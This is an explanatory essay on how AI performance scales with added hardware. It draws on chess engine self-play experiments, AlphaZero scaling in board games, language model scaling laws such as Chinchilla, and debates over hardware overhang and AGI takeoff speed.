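# How AI capability scales with added hardware: evidence from algorithms, human brains and other species

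## What it means for intelligence to scale with hardware

AI programs usually do better when they have more computing power. A chess program on a faster machine looks further ahead in the same time, and a language model (a program that learns to predict text, the basis of current chatbots) makes fewer errors if its developer uses more computation to train it. The size of the improvement is harder to determine, and it matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. If a little extra hardware makes such a system far more capable, very strong systems could appear soon after the first modest one. If the gains are small, the first AGI might stay close to human ability until somebody found better methods or computing became much cheaper.

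Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is used once, to produce a model, while inference compute is used every time the model runs. "Compute" can also mean computing capacity, which depends on how many chips a company has. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the word this way. Capacity multiplied by running time gives the amount of calculation, so a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^20 FLOP in a day.

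*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), a short page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, states the hardware question plainly. If a general system running on a quantity of hardware h reaches a measurable performance p, how does p change when h increases and the algorithms stay approximately the same? Holding the algorithms roughly constant matters because hardware and methods improve together in practice, and a forecaster who credits the whole gain to hardware will expect too much from adding more of it.

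### Why the exponent matters

The simplest way to make the question precise is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Let h = 1 stand for hardware that costs as much as a human worker, let p = 1 stand for that worker's performance, and let p = h^a. The exponent a is then the elasticity of performance, the percentage change in p for a one percent change in h. Returns are superlinear if a is above 1, so that doubling the hardware more than doubles performance, and sublinear if a is below 1. Here is what happens to a system that starts level with the worker and then gets 64 times the hardware:

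| Exponent a | Performance at h = 2 | Performance at h = 64 | Performance per unit of hardware at h = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 512 | 8 |

With a = 1.5, anyone who can build a machine that matches a human at human cost can also build one that costs as much as 64 people and does the work of 512. AI Impacts was concerned about this possibility and gave the example of an entity 64 times as costly as a human "yet almost incomparably better at thinking". With a = 0.5, a machine that costs as much as 64 people does the work of only eight, and enlarging it further yields even less work for the money. Its owner would do better to run 64 separate human-level systems, at least on work that divides into 64 parts.

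Superlinear returns would also let machines compete with people sooner. Suppose a program achieves about 3 percent of a human's performance on hardware that costs as much as a human. With a = 1.5, a thousand times the hardware raises its performance by a factor of about 31,600, so it matches a thousand people at the cost of a thousand people. One enormous machine would then match humans on value for money well before a cheap machine could match one person.

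Besides the exponent, it matters how much hardware the first human-level system needs. Suppose the software matches a human at a thousandth of a human's cost. Even with a = 0.5, adding hardware until the system costs as much as one person would make it about 32 times as good as that person. AI Impacts gave this case as one reason some people expect AI to move quickly from subhuman to superhuman ability.

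*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, gives an economic argument against that expectation. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would add it early because it would be a cheap improvement. By the time any given level of AGI arrived, they would already be running it on very large amounts of hardware, with little room for a sudden increase. The argument is stronger when developers know about the returns and can afford the machines. It is weaker if a new algorithm abruptly makes large machines worth having, and AI Impacts acknowledged that such a discontinuity would alter the conclusion.

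Real systems need not follow one exponent over their whole range. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord studied a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which showed how far several fixed models got as they spent more on each task. METR measures each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord found that each model's horizon at first grew faster than its cost (superlinear returns), up to a "sweet spot", and more slowly after that (sublinear returns). He placed the start of the plateau where a 10 percent increase in cost buys a 1 percent longer horizon, an elasticity of 0.1. Between the sweet spot and the plateau, his figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, imply an elasticity of roughly 0.3. The model cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks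 and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models might be too high, but an error that multiplied them all by the same factor would not change the elasticity.

### The choice of unit

A more stubborn difficulty is that how p scales with hardware depends on how p is measured. AI Impacts offered two suppositions, as hypotheticals rather than estimates. The first is that every doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, so a system that starts at 100 reaches 220 after six doublings, at 64 times the hardware. Measured in IQ, the gains are logarithmic, since the first 20 points take one extra unit of hardware and the last 20 take 32. The second is that a mind 20 points above the smartest human could conquer areas of science on which thousands of scientists have made no headway. Measured in discoveries,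 the doubling that took the same machine from the smartest human's level to 20 points above it would be worth more than the labour of all those scientists.

IQ is an especially awkward unit because it has no true zero. Test makers construct the scale by ranking people against one another, with the average at 100, so "twice the IQ" means nothing and one cannot calculate an elasticity from it. Even among units that do allow ratios, the choice of unit can change the result. If a system's problem-solving rate grows as h^0.5 and the economic value of its work grows as the cube of that rate, value grows as h^1.5, and the system moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. A report of "diminishing" returns to hardware therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity is being measured.

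Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a recent version of the argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew exponentially with intelligence, it would follow a power law in resources, so faster growth would eventually exceed any fixed power of resources. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. His conclusion depends almost entirely on the second claim, for which he gave no measurements. OpenAI also relies on such investment.

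Ord has described the first claim much less favourably. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, which is an elasticity of roughly −0.05. He accepted that this relation, known as a scaling law, holds over many orders of magnitude, which is much of what Altman praised in it, but he still thought the improvement was poor for the compute required. People who accept the scaling law can still disagree about how much halving the error is worth.

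Time horizons seem to offer a way to put a value on capability, because working time has a price. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a system that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much per task, so it is a worse buy if its cost more than doubles. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* set out that reasoning and found it implausible. The objection has some merit, because a firm may not be able to replace one month-long project with twenty unconnected days of work, in which case the longer horizon is worth more than the wage suggests. How much more is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the kind of work. For AGI, the relevant question is how extra hardware affects what AI Impacts called "metrics that matter to us".

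### What extra hardware buys

The letter h also covers several uses of extra hardware. A developer can use it to train a larger model. A user can let an existing model think longer about each task, which for a language model means producing more tokens (words or parts of words) before it answers. The owner of the chips can run more copies of the model, or run each copy faster. Strictly speaking, only the larger model is a new system, produced by the same training method at greater size. It is also the closest match to a bigger brain, because both are bigger networks, whereas longer thinking resembles giving the same brain more time.

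*Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his related division of superintelligence into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Faster chips and more copies lead fairly directly to the first two. Disagreements over returns to hardware are mostly about whether larger models and longer thinking lead to the third.

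Speed is the easiest effect of added hardware to isolate. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* describes an option that runs the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times the output speed for a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The option cost six times the normal price when it first appeared in February 2026, according to Simon Willison's blog post *Claude* (2026). Price is a loose guide to hardware because it includes the company's profit margin, but on these figures users paid six times as much for a gain that would not affect scores on a test without a time limit.

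The number of copies seems to scale most predictably with hardware, since twice the chips can run twice as many. Estimates of how many people those copies equal depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 10^25 FLOP of inference a day, and that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they produce about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. Counting the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people an hour lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing capacity by a common guess at the brain's computing rate, 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about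 100,000. Epoch added that these "workers" could not replace as many employees, because the models were unable to do many human tasks however much compute they used.

Running more copies of a model, having each think longer and running each faster all draw on the same chips. Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that if a model must think 100 times as long to reach a given level, its owner can run only 1 percent as many copies at that level. A forecast of "a million AIs" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives how much and how fast each one thinks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of near-term AI development, projects about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6 percent of a leading company's compute. These are not equivalent to 50 million ordinary researchers, because a fast thinker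 can finish a long chain of dependent steps that many slower ones cannot divide among themselves.

### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, many powerful systems will be running almost as soon as the first one is. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful systems will stay rare for a while.

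The worry predates that definition. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) reports a talk he gave with Carl Shulman on what happens if software is the bottleneck. They examined the argument that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, will make human-level processors cheap by perhaps 2040, that this will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and that an "intelligence explosion" will follow as AI systems speed up their own improvement. Sandberg and Shulman thought that such an explosion would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early. This is presumably because each year that hardware improves while the software is still missing adds to the computing power the software can use once it exists.

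An overhang could arise under current practice because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which can then be used to run it. Forethought's essay cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies. AI Impacts had earlier argued, in its analysis of discontinuities, that ease of copying does not by itself produce a jump in ability, though it enlarges one that has another cause. New software usually replaces slightly worse software that already runs on as many machines.

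Long thinking makes a large overhang less likely. Ord argued that each tenfold increase in inference could raise the price of the first human-level systems by up to ten times, perhaps enough that they would at first cost more than the people they matched. Estimates based on 2025 prices differ on whether models cost less than people. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Ord read the METR chart as showing that OpenAI's o3, at the limit of its ability, cost $350 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a person. These figures are compatible if models are cheap on tasks well within their ability and expensive on tasks at its limit, where the first human-level AGI would by definition be working.

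*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on an online forum, complains that researchers use the term in several senses, and suggests that the best definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This differs from the stock of chips on which a finished system could run. A large stock may also already be in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading companies, but suggests that smaller developers and other kinds of AI model already use a good part of it.

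### The four lines of evidence

AI Impacts listed four possible sources of evidence on how intelligence scales with hardware. The first is existing algorithms, since one can run a narrow program on more hardware and measure the change. The second is humans, among whom brain size and intelligence are related. The third is other animals, where the group pointed to brain size relative to body size. The fourth is the possibility that more hardware makes whole new tasks feasible, and the group suggested asking researchers what earlier increases in computing power had let them do.

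It stated, "We have not investigated this question". It had not reviewed the literature on human or animal brains or established how large an issue the new tasks were. The four lines of evidence also differ in what they can show. An experimenter can double a program's hardware and keep the code fixed, but nobody can do the same to a brain, and species differ in many ways besides brain size. New tasks fit the formula p = h^a worst, because performance on them is zero until the hardware passes some threshold, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

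## Game programs run on more or less hardware

Board games provide the cleanest measurements of how extra hardware affects a program's performance. A chess program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has twice the computing power. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to judge the quality of the play.

### The Elo scale

An Elo rating is a number that predicts the results of games between any two players, human or machine. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

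E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 rating points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. The expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so it is the same for two beginners 200 points apart as for two champions 200 points apart. The best humans are rated 2800 or a little more and the best engines (chess-playing programs) above 3600, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. At those ratings, the human would be expected to score about one point in 100 games.

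Elo, like IQ, has no true zero, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) shows how to convert it to a scale that does. Each player has a strength s, defined so that A's expected score against B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Strength in this sense means only the odds of scoring against an opponent. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength, and a lead of about 120 means twice the strength. If a program gains the same number of Elo points from every doubling of hardware, its strength therefore follows a power law, with an exponent equal to the gain per doubling divided by 120. At 120 Elo per doubling, strength rises in direct proportion to hardware, even though the rating rises only with the logarithm of hardware.

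### Chess programs that play themselves

A traditional engine chooses a move by search. It tries its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth, then scores the resulting positions with a formula. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A faster computer searches deeper in the same time.

Ken Thompson pioneered measurements of how chess strength grows with search depth, using Belle, his chess machine and the computer world champion at the time. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this work and its successors. In 1982 Thompson ran 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply, covering depths of 3 to 8 plies. An extra ply added 246 Elo on average, and the gain did not decline at any depth. In 1983 he and Joe Condon ran 300 games among versions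 searching 4 to 9 plies. The average gain was 217 Elo per ply, with a slight hint of a decline from six plies onwards.

A ply is a unit of search depth, so the gain per ply has to be converted to a gain per doubling of speed. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 5.5, an assumption from that period, then 246 Elo per ply is about 100 Elo per doubling. In 1994, Mysliwietz varied the hardware itself with Zugzwang, a program that ran on many processors at once. He measured 109 Elo per doubling over nine successive doublings, again without a decline in the gain.

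Heinz thought that none of these experiments included enough games. If one version beats another by 15 points to 5, the formula he used gives a 95 percent interval of 56 to 94 percent for the winner's true expected score, which is a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo. With a range that wide, an experiment could easily miss a real decline. He therefore had Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, play 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less. The last column below shows the gain recalculated from his counts with the draws left out.

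| Depths (plies) | Games | Wins for deeper search | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Elo gain, decided games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 243 |
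| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 191 |

The ordinary Elo gain fell by half between the second match and the last. Haworth later reanalysed the statistics and found somewhat stronger evidence for decreasing returns than Heinz had claimed. Test data from the developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, also suggest decreasing returns. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making the program 1 percent faster adds 2.10 Elo in short games but 1.43 in longer ones, where it already searches more deeply. Those figures correspond to strength exponents of about 1.2 and 0.8, though they hold only for small speed-ups.

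### How much of the decline comes from draws

Strong players draw more often, and each draw pulls the measured difference between them towards zero. In Heinz's matches, the deeper version lost about as often in the last match as in the first, but it won less and drew more. Its Elo gain fell by 47 percent when calculated from all games and by 24 percent when calculated from decided games alone, so draws explain roughly half of the decline. Most of the remaining fall comes from the final match, which had only 500 decided games, and its difference from the previous match could be due to chance.

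The results were similar when fastgm tested the engine Komodo 14 in *Elo gain by core doubling*, playing 3,000 games for each doubling of the number of processor threads. Going from one thread to two added 78 Elo, and going from 32 to 64 added 33, while draws rose from 67.7 to 80.9 percent. These figures imply that the side with more threads won about 84 percent of the games that weren't drawn in the first case and about 75 percent in the second. The final doubling, to 128 threads, added only 4 Elo, but the machine had just 64 cores. Coordinating threads also uses up some computation, so part of the decline comes from the hardware rather than from extra search helping less.

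Some chess programmers prefer a rating that ignores draws, which they call Wilo. *Wilo rating properties from FGRL rating lists*, a forum post, compares the same engines at two speeds, with nearly 60 times as much thinking time at the slower one. In its data, the Elo differences between engines shrank by 46 percent at the slower speed, but the Wilo differences showed no such compression. Larry Kaufman, an engine developer, claimed in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021) that gains from thinking time also do not shrink when draws are ignored, and suspected that they might even grow. The Fritz and Komodo figures do not fully support him, since the advantage in decided games shrank somewhat in both.

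Whether to leave draws out depends on the question. If perfect play leads to a draw, a faster computer cannot much improve a nearly perfect engine's score against another one. A participant in the thread *Doubling of time control* extrapolated tests of Komodo to a rating of 3700 to 3800, where doubling the time would bring no gain and every game against itself would end in a draw. Extra hardware would then not help the engine win, but it might still change its moves. Heinz described an experiment by Hyatt and Newborn in which the engine Crafty, at depths of 9 to 14 plies, still switched to a new best move in about 15 to 17 percent of positions with each extra ply. The new move is not necessarily better. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends partly on how well the program evaluates positions.

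### A modern engine on an old computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke asked how little hardware Stockfish 8 would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish 8 is a modern engine that uses traditional search without a neural network.

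hippke simulated older hardware by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older engines, and hippke used published benchmarks to convert search speed into MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Stockfish had a rating of roughly 3400 at about 100,000 MIPS and fell below Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. On this estimate, better software could have beaten Kasparov three years earlier on a home computer. The largest gap between Stockfish and older engines was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

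The conversion to old hardware favours Stockfish. In the benchmarks hippke cited, a Pentium-150 searched about 20 positions per second for each MIPS, compared with 47 on a modern processor. He accepted that this difference was equivalent to about 18 months of hardware progress, and that the gigabyte of memory he allowed, almost unheard of on a 486, might account for up to another year. Together these corrections could remove most of the three-year lead, though a desktop computer would still have replaced a supercomputer. Benchmarks also cannot correct for the fact that Stockfish's developers refined it through large numbers of test games on computers that did not exist in 1994.

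A gain of 550 Elo from about 1,500 times the speed is a modest return on hardware. It averages 52 Elo per doubling, a strength exponent of 0.43, but the gain per doubling shrank as speed rose. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke found that halving the thinking time reduced strength much more at low speeds than at modern speeds, where the loss was only 14 Elo, though that figure came from just 100 games. Data he added for comparison from the engine Houdini 3 show the trend more clearly. Doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 Elo, from 256,000 to 512,000 added 134, and from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. Houdini's returns in strength were therefore superlinear up to roughly half a million positions per move and sublinear beyond that.

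### Training compute and board size in Hex

Extra hardware helps a traditional engine only while it is playing. AlphaZero, an algorithm that DeepMind introduced in 2017, can also use it in training, before play begins. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning. A search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then trains on games that the two together play against themselves. Training starts from random play and needs no human games.

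Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to set the top of the Elo scale, and recorded the best rating any model reached for each amount of training compute.

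On every board, the best rating stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as the 3×3. Results from the small boards predicted those from the larger ones well. Jones found no sudden jumps in performance, though he had wondered whether they would occur, as if a model had discovered a key insight.

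At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute, a player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 70 percent, which Jones rounded to two-thirds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out to him that a very simple game gives exactly two-thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Perhaps a Hex player has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player that picks the better strategy wins. Jones noted that the similarity between the two results might be a coincidence.

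Jones also found that, on the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search, down to the point where it barely searched at all. For example, a program that had examined 150 positions per move could keep its rating while examining only 10. Extra training is therefore more worthwhile for a program that will play many games, because training happens once and search is repeated at every move. Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He later attributed this to a difference in the tasks, since search has to solve only the position on the board, while training must prepare the network for every position it might meet. For any one trained model, the rating followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, so the gains flattened even though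 Hex has no draws.

### Playing strength and model size

Neumann and Gros studied the effects of network size and training compute separately. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate part of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and calculated ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. When training was long enough that it didn't limit the larger networks, playing strength grew as a power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

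The expected score of network A against network B is therefore 1 / (1 + (N_B/N_A)^0.88), where N is the number of parameters. If A is twice the size of B, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.5^0.88) = 0.65, so it can expect 65 points from 100 games, a lead of 106 Elo. With ten times the parameters, it can expect 88 points. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) simplifies the relation further by making relative performance proportional to relative size, which would give a network twice the size of its opponent 67 points instead of 65.

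Larger networks also need more training. Among agents of the best size for their training compute, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, so an agent with twice the compute of its opponent has an expected score of only 59 percent. The best size grew as compute to the power of about 0.62, so doubling the network takes about three times the training compute. Under Gros's simplified rule, that compute grows as the square of size, it would take four times as much.

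| What doubles | Elo gain | Strength exponent | Expected score against the undoubled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched, Belle (1982) | 100 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Processing speed, Zugzwang | 109 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Search speed, Stockfish 8 (average) | 52 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Training compute, Hex | 150 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Training compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 66 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Network size, Connect Four and Pentago | 106 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

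The exponent for training compute is more than twice as high in Hex as in the other two games, although all three experiments used AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games themselves or from the shape of the networks, since Jones made his deeper as well as wider. They also thought better tuning might change their exponents, and considered the existence of a power law more important than the exponent's value. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they stressed that a developer can use the power law to work out in advance which network size will give the highest rating for a given budget.

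In the match between a network and one twice its size, the larger network used more compute per move, because both sides ran the same number of search steps and each step takes more compute with a larger network. When Neumann and Gros gave all the agents equal compute per move instead, the smaller ones could search further and the advantage of size was much smaller. The trend no longer held for the largest networks, which could run only a few steps.

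### What games leave out

In every one of these games, no amount of hardware can take a program beyond perfect play. Connect Four agents stopped improving once they were within about 10 Elo of a perfect player. Nobody knows of a comparable limit in science or engineering, so the flat end of a game's performance curve is poor evidence that returns to hardware would flatten in those fields. The steep part of the curve is also hard to generalize from, because it depends on conditions that most work lacks.

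One of these conditions is that the program can generate its own training data. AlphaZero does this by playing games, so more chips directly produce more experience. Neumann and Gros contrasted this with robotics, where a model needs real interactions with its surroundings. Similarly, doubling the speed of the computer that plans a month-long laboratory experiment does not shorten the experiment. Games also have exact rules and a definite result, so a program can follow a line of play to its end and determine whether it won. Someone choosing a research project has no such test, and extra search helps less when the searcher cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones.

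Jones thought that the smooth curves, with no sudden jumps, might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. His models also had only one task. Game programs became much better at their own games with thousands of times more hardware, but these results don't show whether a general system given more hardware would become able to do new kinds of work.

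## Training language models with more compute

Game programs are judged by wins and losses, but developers of language models first measure how well a model predicts text. Training begins with a long phase called pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Researchers can repeat this phase at many sizes while keeping the method fixed, much as the chess programmers did with search depth.

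### The loss and the scaling law

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The developer averages this over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent.

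The loss cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Several words could follow "she opened the", and even a perfect predictor must divide its probability among them. The part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute increases. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the formula that most later work starts from. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model they built to test it:

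L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

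Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. For Chinchilla, the total is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

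A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used a similar amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from the limited data. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team instead recommended increasing model size and data at about the same rate, and this change of method alone made each FLOP more useful.

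Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out what happens when the developer always chooses the best split. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate, so they combine into one:

L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is a constant. Lu argues that C in this law is best understood as "logical compute", the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would need, with every parameter active and all numbers at the same precision. Better chips, rougher arithmetic or smarter scheduling can deliver the same logical compute with less electricity and equipment. An exponent from a scaling law therefore gives the return on calculation, and the return on money or chips depends on how cheaply the developer can turn them into calculation.

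### How fast the returns diminish

The excess loss, L − E, follows a power law in compute. Doubling compute multiplies the excess loss by 2^−κ, and halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. Because κ is small and the second exponent is 1/κ, modest differences between estimates of κ lead to very large differences in the compute required.

Lu illustrates the law with κ = 0.063, which he fixes for a chart rather than estimating from data. At that value, doubling compute cuts excess loss by about 4 percent, and halving excess loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute. Hoffmann's own exponents give κ = 0.154, at which halving excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. They found a higher irreducible loss of about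 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which imply κ = 0.178.

| Source of the exponent | κ | What falls | Fall per doubling of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | Total loss | 3.4% | 1,000,000 times |
| Lu (illustration only) | 0.063 | Excess loss | 4.3% | 60,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | Excess loss | 10% | 90 times |
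| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | Excess loss | 12% | 50 times |

Ord's estimate that halving the error takes a million times the compute matches the first row. Kaplan's law has no irreducible term, so it describes total loss as if it were heading for zero. Fitting such a law to a curve that levels off at 1.7 or 1.8 gives a very shallow power law. Much of the gap between a million and 90 arises because the first figure is for halving the total loss, while the second is for halving only the part above the irreducible level.

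How large the benefit of halving the excess loss looks depends just as much on the unit. For a model like Chinchilla, halving it would take 90 times the compute and lower total loss from 1.94 to about 1.81, a fall of 6 percent. The probability the model typically gives the correct token would rise from about 14 to 16 percent. These small gains multiply along a text, so the probability of a typical 100-token passage would rise about 200,000-fold.

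Developers have so far been able to pay for such increases. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes a little over three years and a 60,000-fold increase takes eight. But only a factor of about 1.5 a year came from cheaper hardware, while a factor of about 2.5 came from rising investment. If investment stopped growing, a 90-fold increase would take 11 years.

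More hardware is also not enough by itself, because the law's predictions depend on data growing along with the model. With Hoffmann's exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about 12 times as much text. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85 if it were trained only on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, so unlimited hardware would remove only a third of the excess loss. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing more games against itself. Language model developers have partly done the same by training on model-generated text and solutions, and Genewein and colleagues think that such data might overcome a shortage relatively smoothly. They also caution that scaling laws have predicted well only over a limited range, and that simple ones sometimes break down.

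### Turning test results into one score

Users want a language model to write working code or answer questions correctly, but the Chinchilla formula predicts only its loss. Researchers have to find out how loss relates to these abilities by testing models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero on them and models a few years later score near 100 percent.

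Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

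score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

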